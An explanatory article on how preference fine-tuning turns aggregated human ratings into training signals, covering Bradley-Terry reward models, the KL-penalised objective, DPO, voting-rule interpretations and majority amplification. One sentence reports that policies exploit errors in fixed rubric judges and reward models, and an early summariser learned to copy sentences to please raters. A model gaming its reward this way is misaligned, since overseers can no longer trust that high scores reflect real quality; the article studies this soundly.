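# How fine-tuning on aggregated human ratings shapes what language models say

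## How human ratings become a training signal

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer combines many thousands of these choices into one score, then trains the model to produce responses that score well. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with ChatGPT in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that RLHF mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

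Human ratings are only one influence on what a model says. The model already has strong tendencies before anyone rates it, the training objective limits how far ratings can change it, and developers now also use feedback that doesn't come from humans. To tell these influences apart, we first need to know what each training step does.

### The model before anyone rates it

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability of coming next to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives "Paris" a 0.6 probability of being the first token, then a 0.5 probability of ending the response there. The one-word answer has probability 0.3, and all other responses share the remaining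 0.7. Researchers call the model, seen this way, a policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Since the probabilities sum to one, training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely.

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

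Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by continuing next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 such prompts, most of them written by contractors, for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert estimates that a good recent SFT set has around a million prompts, and machine-written examples now work best on most tasks.

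*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the objective used in imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. Imitation also provides no examples of what to avoid. Comparisons provide such examples and a way to distinguish important errors from trivial ones.

### Who compares, and under what instructions

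*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Choosing the best of several responses was easier and, on synthetic tasks, almost as informative, which is a reason to ask raters for comparisons instead of scores.

InstructGPT is still one of the better documented examples of how human ratings are collected. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often a candidate's rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI instructed the contractors in writing to favor responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these conflicted, they were to put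 helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI suggested that contractors ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced several hundred thousand comparisons. To save money, OpenAI assigned most of them to only one contractor each. When several people judged the same responses, they agreed about 73% of the time. That rate is not unusually low, since Stiennon and colleagues report the same rate among their own project's researchers on the narrower task of judging summaries. Ziegler and colleagues used four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement. Their researchers agreed with one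 another about 60% of the time and with their hired raters only 38% to 46% of the time.

The business of collecting human ratings has grown since. Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from specialised vendors, where a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response the rater preferred for training. Developers also collect comparisons and thumbs-up ratings from ordinary chatbot users. They prefer to gather judgments on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models write differently.

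### From choices to a score

The next step turns wins and losses into numbers. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score r and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

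The developer finds the scores by minimising the average loss over the whole dataset. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the choices, and for one comparison it is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Take 100 raters who compare A with B, of whom 60 choose A. If d is the score gap, the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives

d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

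At that gap the loss is 0.673. Treating the two responses as equal would give a slightly higher loss of 0.693, while an overconfident gap of 2 would give 0.927. The 40 dissenters therefore reduce the fitted gap, which would be 2.20 if 90 raters had chosen A. A unanimous vote has no best finite gap, since the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

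The gap of 0.41 depends only on how many raters chose each response. It would be the same whether 40 of the 100 raters firmly preferred B or all 100 were wavering. Combining raters this way amounts to a voting rule.

Developers don't collect 100 votes on each pair, and people couldn't score every possible response. Developers therefore train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model, usually the SFT version, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model is typically trained on one vote per pair, so it has to estimate something like a 60-to-40 split from many similar pairs. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new raters by splitting their contractors into five groups. The models predicted the choices of raters whose votes they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Raters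 agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

### The objective

RLHF then trains the policy to score well without moving too far from where it started. The starting point, normally the SFT model, is the reference policy. In words, the objective is the average reward minus a charge for moving away. In symbols, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

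E is the average over prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β is the weight of the penalty on that divergence.

For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over responses of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the divergence is

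0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The divergence would be zero if the policy had not changed. It depends heavily on the policy's starting probabilities. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 50% gives a divergence of about 1.61, eight times the earlier figure, so promoting a response the starting model almost never writes incurs a large penalty.

If A has the fitted score of 0.41 and B has a score of 0, moving from an even split to 80/20 raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.12. This gain outweighs the penalty of 0.02 when β = 0.1, but not the penalty of 0.19 when β = 1. The developer's choice of β therefore determines whether the same rater preference moves the model that far.

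Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason. They asked raters to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Three methods use the comparisons in quite different ways.

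The original form of RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, the software subtracts the KL penalty, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. Human choices enter only through the reward model. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a reward model that then scored two million generated responses, so its errors could influence the policy many times.

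*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and uses that score directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. A response scores above zero if the policy now gives it more probability than the reference policy did. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the score gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14. This corresponds to a 53% predicted chance that the preferred response wins the comparison. Training raises or lowers the gap until such predictions fit the recorded choices. DPO aims at the same objective as RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new responses during training.

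Best-of-N is a still simpler method, in which the developer draws N responses from the model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change. There is no β to set, and a larger N makes the selection stricter. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the kept responses, the method is called rejection sampling.

### From video games to InstructGPT

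Most of this method predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then fitted a reward function to their choices. The agent learned many of the tasks with feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description. But when the model was trained to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

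Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their raters much more closely, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured it at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their contractors and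 themselves.

### The mix since 2025

Human comparisons are now used alongside other kinds of feedback, including AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging. Lambert estimated in 2026 that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim that human data has low bias needs some care, since Lambert also lists biases that human raters pass on, including a preference for long answers and for agreement. Nobody outside the leading developers knows the exact balance of human and AI data used for the latest models, but Lambert says human data has clearly not disappeared.

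The other is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combines both kinds. Its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, used rejection sampling to build a new SFT set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models for separate domains and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has nine such specialists. Human ratings may then affect the final model only through some of the specialists.

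Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a prompt, fall between subjective preferences and verifiable correctness. An AI judge checks the criteria one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers also combine different signals in one reward. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together rubric scores, an overall judgment and code-based checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites one experiment in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

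Training on AI feedback can produce writing that people prefer, even without human ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for creative writing on AI comparisons against a changing rubric, with no human annotation. Human judges preferred its output to the base model's 70.5% of the time, but this result does not show how the method compares with training on human ratings.

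If a result about these newer signals follows from the objective, it also applies to human ratings, because the optimiser receives a number and the arithmetic is the same whatever its source. Such results include the effect of β and the risk that a policy exploits errors in a fixed scorer, which Motwani and colleagues report for both rubric judges and learned reward models. The Bradley-Terry calculation also applies to AI comparisons, since developers fit them in the same way as human ones.

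The scorer's particular preferences do not carry over from human ratings to other training signals. Lambert cites evidence that AI judges favour their own writing, so a habit that a model learns from AI feedback may reflect the judge's preferences and not people's. Verifiable rewards differ even more from human ratings, because there is no disagreement to average and a correct answer is rewarded however few people would have chosen it. They are useful here mainly as a control. If a model's answers become less varied under verifiable rewards as well as under human ratings, the raters' taste cannot be the whole cause.

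## How one score combines raters who disagree

Aggregation turns the preferences of many raters into a single number, r(x, y), for each response y to a prompt x. That number is the same regardless of who is asking. The same preferences can favor different responses depending on how they are combined, just as the same ballots can elect different winners under different voting rules. To judge whether the number is a good summary, we need to know why the raters disagreed.

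### Three reasons for a split vote

Suppose 60% of votes favour response A over response B. The split could come from noise, if every rater thinks A is slightly better but judges inconsistently, choosing it about six times in ten. It could also come from a difference in values, if 60% of raters always want the blunt answer, A, and 40% always want the gentle one, B. Or the raters may share the same values but differ in their circumstances. If A is a terse explanation that suits experts, it may have won 60% of the votes only because 60% of the raters were experts.

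Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's expertise. Their formal definition is broad enough to include noise, the rater's values and the instructions the rater was given. For example, if some raters judge helpfulness, others judge harmlessness, and the developer pools their votes, the reward model's inputs don't show which criterion each rater used.

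All three explanations produce the same votes and the same fitted gap of 0.41. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish them, because noisy raters would often change their answers and the others would not. But developers usually collect one vote per pair.

It matters whether raters disagree because of noise or because of their values, since averaging handles noise well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their average value to raters if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on its shape). Differences in values need not meet these conditions, because one response may divide raters sharply while another leaves them all lukewarm.

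### Why the fit is a Borda count

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks options by how often they win against the others. For a response a, it is

BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a beats b)

where P(a beats b) is the share of raters who choose a, and a comparison of a with itself counts as a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in exactly this order. Their proof assumes that every response can receive any score, that comparisons are unlimited, and that all pairs are equally likely to come up. The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

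The proof starts from the loss in the previous section. If we raise r(a) slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a beats c)], summed over the other responses c

At the best fit this slope is zero for every response, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c)

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for response a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, though not necessarily its result in any particular pairing.

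Let f(t) be the predicted average win rate against the whole set for a hypothetical response with score t. A higher t always gives a higher f(t). Since f(r(a)) equals BC(a) for every response a, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this rule has a surprising result. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

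Among five raters, red beats green 5–0, and blue beats both red and green 3–2. That gives red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although blue is the favourite of three of the five raters.

With green's score set at 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives red 1.55 and blue 1.24. The predictions from these scores are wrong for every pair, and for red against blue they have the wrong winner:

| Pair | Actual votes | Prediction from the scores |
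|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The totals do match. Red's two predictions add up to 1.40, as do its two actual results.

Red wins because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. They add that the classic criticism of Borda is that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

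Red wins only because green is among the options, even though green is nobody's favourite. Without green, blue beats red 3–2. Red's win rate is 40 points higher than blue's against green, and 10 points lower against either of the other colours, so red leads only if green makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison. In preference fine-tuning, a language model usually generates the responses being compared, so a change in what it tends to generate can change the winner even if no rater changes their mind.

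Near-duplicate responses cause the same problem, since a model may express one answer in twenty slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must then decide how to measure how similar two responses are.

How developers prepare the votes can matter just as much. Some replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces a different voting rule, called Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now comes first.

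Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also rewards tactical voting. If blue's three supporters falsely ranked green above red, red would drop to 4 wins, and blue would come first with 6.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters with these rankings, then trained the model with PPO to name a favourite colour. It chose red almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it chose blue almost every time. This confirms the arithmetic, but the experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers, which is close to the ideal conditions of the proof. In practice, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

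### What votes leave out

Votes also leave out how much people care. Suppose ten raters compare A with B. Nine of them gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the tenth loses 20. The vote is 9–1 for A, but the average effect of choosing A is

(9 × 1 − 20)/10 = −1.1

so B is better on average. If the tenth rater lost only 5, the average effect would be +0.4 and A would be better. The vote would still be 9–1, so a method that receives only votes must get one of these cases wrong.

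Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the highest average value. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

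Average value is not obviously the right goal either. It assumes that we can measure one person's gain on the same scale as another's loss, and it gives people with extreme preferences great influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call potentially dangerous. They show that Borda in effect replaces each rater's valuation of a response with its percentile among all the responses, so a disastrous response counts only as last place. This limits the influence of a fanatic, but also that of a student who badly needs the grant.

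People choose more consistently when they care more, so the noise in their choices carries some information about how much they care. This helps with mild preferences but hardly helps with strong ones. Suppose each of the ten raters follows their own Bradley-Terry model. The nine then choose A 73% of the time. The tenth chooses A 0.7% of the time if the loss is 5, and practically never if it is 20. Quadrupling the loss lowers A's expected share of the vote only from 65.9% to 65.8%, because the curve is nearly flat at its ends.

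Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 3 means that raters could end up with a third of what was possible. Each rater values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with a number k for how sharply they choose. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

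(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. For k = 5 this is about 2.5.

Their proof uses a small minority that values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a tiny amount, say 0.01. At k = 5, a minority of about 2.5% makes every comparison an even split. Nobody can then tell from the votes which response is special, even though its average value is 2.5 times that of any other.

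RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at least about k when k is large. It never exceeds the square of the minimum, so it is at most 6.4 when k = 5. With a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that requires raters to compare a very different mix of responses from the one the reference policy generates. They leave open whether it can happen when the two mixes match, which is closer to what developers aim for. All these figures describe worst cases, and nobody has measured such a loss in a deployed model.

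Some of the loss would remain even if all raters agreed. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as the voters and the model's problem-solving strategies as the candidates. A model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it must use the same one for many. A cautious strategy may lose most comparisons by a little and still be the best overall, because it avoids the worst failures. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best one possible. The shortfall factor grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

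One illustration used 50 maths and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which included backtracking, where the model stops to reconsider a step. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, usually preferred the one without backtracking. This is only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

Zhao and colleagues also point to a remedy that takes fairly little effort: raters could give actual scores to a small number of responses, or flag the especially bad ones. In theory, this keeps the loss below a fixed factor, and the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

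### Majorities that go in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1, and green beats red 2–1.

This is a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, because if red scores above blue and blue above green, red must also score above green. Each colour wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% vote share for each colour in every pair, although the preferred colour actually gets 67%.

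In practice, small chance variations in training break the tie between equally scored options, so the model can favor one even when the raters are deadlocked. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a cycle of preferences, the RLHF policy ended up choosing green every time.

### Can one reward represent a divided population?

These results support a broader argument against using a single reward at all:

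1. On some prompts people want different responses, and more careful rating would not bring them together.
2. A reward model gives each response one score, whoever is asking.
3. One set of scores puts all the responses in one order, with one gap between any two of them.
4. To represent a divided population, a reward would have to keep information that such an order lacks, such as who prefers what and how strongly.
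5. So no single reward can represent a divided population.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and Premise 3 is true by arithmetic. Agreement rates don't show how common the prompts in Premise 1 are, though, because noise could explain much of the disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Premise 2 describes standard practice, but a developer can partly avoid it by including facts about the user in the prompt, which reveals some of the hidden context.

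The dispute is about premise 4, because "represent" can mean several things. If it means predicting the vote on one pair, a single reward is enough, since a gap of 0.41 predicts a 60–40 split. But a single reward fails to predict all the votes at once, as the colours show. If "represent" means finding a reasonable compromise, a single score may be enough. If it means giving each group what it wants, any system that gives everyone the same answer will fail, however it is trained.

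Defenders of the single score can point out that the Borda voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality, also called unanimity, which means that if every rater prefers A to B, A ranks higher. It does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the colour example, that ranking is blue, red, green.

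However, the guarantee of unanimity holds only if every response can have any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods can then violate both principles.

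In their counterexample, most comparisons teach the model that more of a certain feature is better. One response has slightly less of that feature than a near-copy, but every rater prefers that response for another reason. The model gets the large differences right but ranks the response everyone prefers below the near-copy. Ge and colleagues construct a more complicated rule that satisfies both principles, but they do not train a language model with it. Real reward models also learn their features during training, so this simple case is only a guide to how they behave. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure of unanimity to richer reward models.

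Another reply is that RLHF differs from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each rater judges only a few, and the raters may not resemble the users. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated, whereas an election has to produce a winner.

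Some requirements from voting theory matter less for reward models. Dai and Fleisig see no clear equivalent of the rule that a majority's first choice must win, and they consider tactical voting a smaller concern when there are so many possible responses. They restate other requirements, including unanimity, to cover unseen responses and raters as well. They also distinguish preferences that a system can personalise from judgments that must apply to everyone. The argument against a single reward is strongest for preferences that can be personalised. How to explain a maths problem can vary with the user, but a developer may need one policy on how to discuss a conspiracy theory.

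### Methods that keep more of the disagreement

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s indicates that raters disagree about the response, though not which raters or why. The developer can then choose cautiously, by ranking responses by the low end of their range instead of the mean. Suppose a risky response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The risky one has the higher mean, but its bottom 1% point is about −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the safe one.

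Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which was which. The share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden context. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers:

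| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical (a probability for each of several score levels) | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since without it both new models did worse than the standard one. The test covered only how the reward models chose between ready-made responses, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which divide more cleanly than people's values do.

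Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities more directly. Gölz and colleagues report that Chakraborty's team argued that RLHF may reflect the preferences of a majority and not those of a minority. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward for each group of raters, then trains the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. If the tenth rater in the earlier example counts as a group, the method selects B.

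It would also choose B if the nine gained 100 each and the tenth lost 1, so a small group can have nearly a veto. The method also requires comparing rewards across groups, which Bradley-Terry scores alone don't allow, because only the gaps within one group's scores have meaning. It also requires knowing or inferring who belongs to which group. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater doesn't give enough information for such egalitarian goals, but two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

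Maximal lotteries use the majority's preference between each pair of responses instead of scores. The rule assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other assignment would beat it in a vote, on average. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. In the five-rater example, that response is blue, whether or not green is an option. In the three-person cycle, each colour gets a probability of one third.

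Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would choose, and training aims for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In practice the policy usually competes against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method of this type, and in the five-rater example it chose blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the raters' preferences formed a cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater. This holds with a KL penalty and regardless of which pairs the raters compare.

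If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and these are the only options, a maximal lottery gives A all the probability rather than dividing it in proportion to support. It also picks A in the nine-to-one example, since it uses no more information about the size of the tenth rater's loss than Borda does.

A developer can preserve a 60–40 split by training several reward models whose combined choices match the raters' votes, an approach Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey. If three of five models favour A and two favour B, picking one at random for each answer would produce A about 60% of the time. A user who wants B would still usually get A, unless the system knew enough about that user to pick the right reward model.

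## How the training objective turns score gaps into probabilities

In the running example, 60 of 100 raters preferred response A to response B, which put A's score 0.41 above B's. An exact formula relates how often the trained model produces A to this gap, to β (the weight of the KL penalty), and to how likely each response was before training. At the settings developers normally use, the trained model can end up hardly ever producing B, even though only 60% of raters preferred A.

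### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so we can write the objective as one average:

E[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a distribution π* that multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

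r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when π = π*. Researchers call π* the target distribution because training moves the policy towards it.

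Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

DPO also gets its scores from the rearranged formula for r(y). As Raheja and Pochhi explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the β ln Z term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in each comparison and DPO never has to compute it.

### How a 60% vote becomes 98%

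Suppose A and B are equally likely before training. The score gap of 0.41 is ln(60/40), so at β = 1 the policy's odds are 1.5 to 1 and it produces A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy produces A 98.3% of the time. At β = 0.05 it produces A 99.97% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two responses, the objective raises the vote shares to the power 1/β. They report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces A when both responses start out equally likely.

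| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With more than two responses, the objective amplifies the highest-scoring response, which may not be the majority's favourite. In the colour example, three of the five raters preferred blue to red, but red had the higher Bradley-Terry score. If all three colours start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 outputs red about 95% of the time.

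Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If everyone slightly prefers A but judges inconsistently, a model that nearly always produces A is giving people what they want. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset used by Slocum and colleagues, who acknowledge that much of this may be random error that favouring the majority helps to remove. But if 40% of people really want B, the same model almost never gives them what they want.

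### Head starts survive training

Now suppose A and B have the same score, but the starting model is ten times more likely to produce A than B. The exponential factor is exp(0) = 1, so A is still ten times more likely after training, whatever the value of β. If A and B are the only good responses, the trained model produces A about 91% of the time and B about 9%, even though raters have no preference between them.

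A ten-to-one head start offsets a score gap of β ln 10, which is 2.30 at β = 1 but only 0.23 at β = 0.1. If B has that head start in the earlier example, where the vote was 60–40 for A, the optimal policy produces A 13% of the time at β = 1, 85% at β = 0.1 and 99.7% at β = 0.05. The two responses are equally likely when β is about 0.18.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked this calculation in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One output had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%. Another had a reward of 1.0 but a starting probability of only 0.26%. The formula predicts that the trained policy switches from favoring the initially likelier output to favoring the higher-reward one as β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

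So the starting model constrains the outcome as much as the ratings do, and when two responses have tied scores, it alone determines the outcome. A ten-to-one head start is also small for whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If two responses are 100 tokens long and the starting model makes every token in one 5% more likely than its counterpart in the other, the first response starts out about 130 times as likely as the second.

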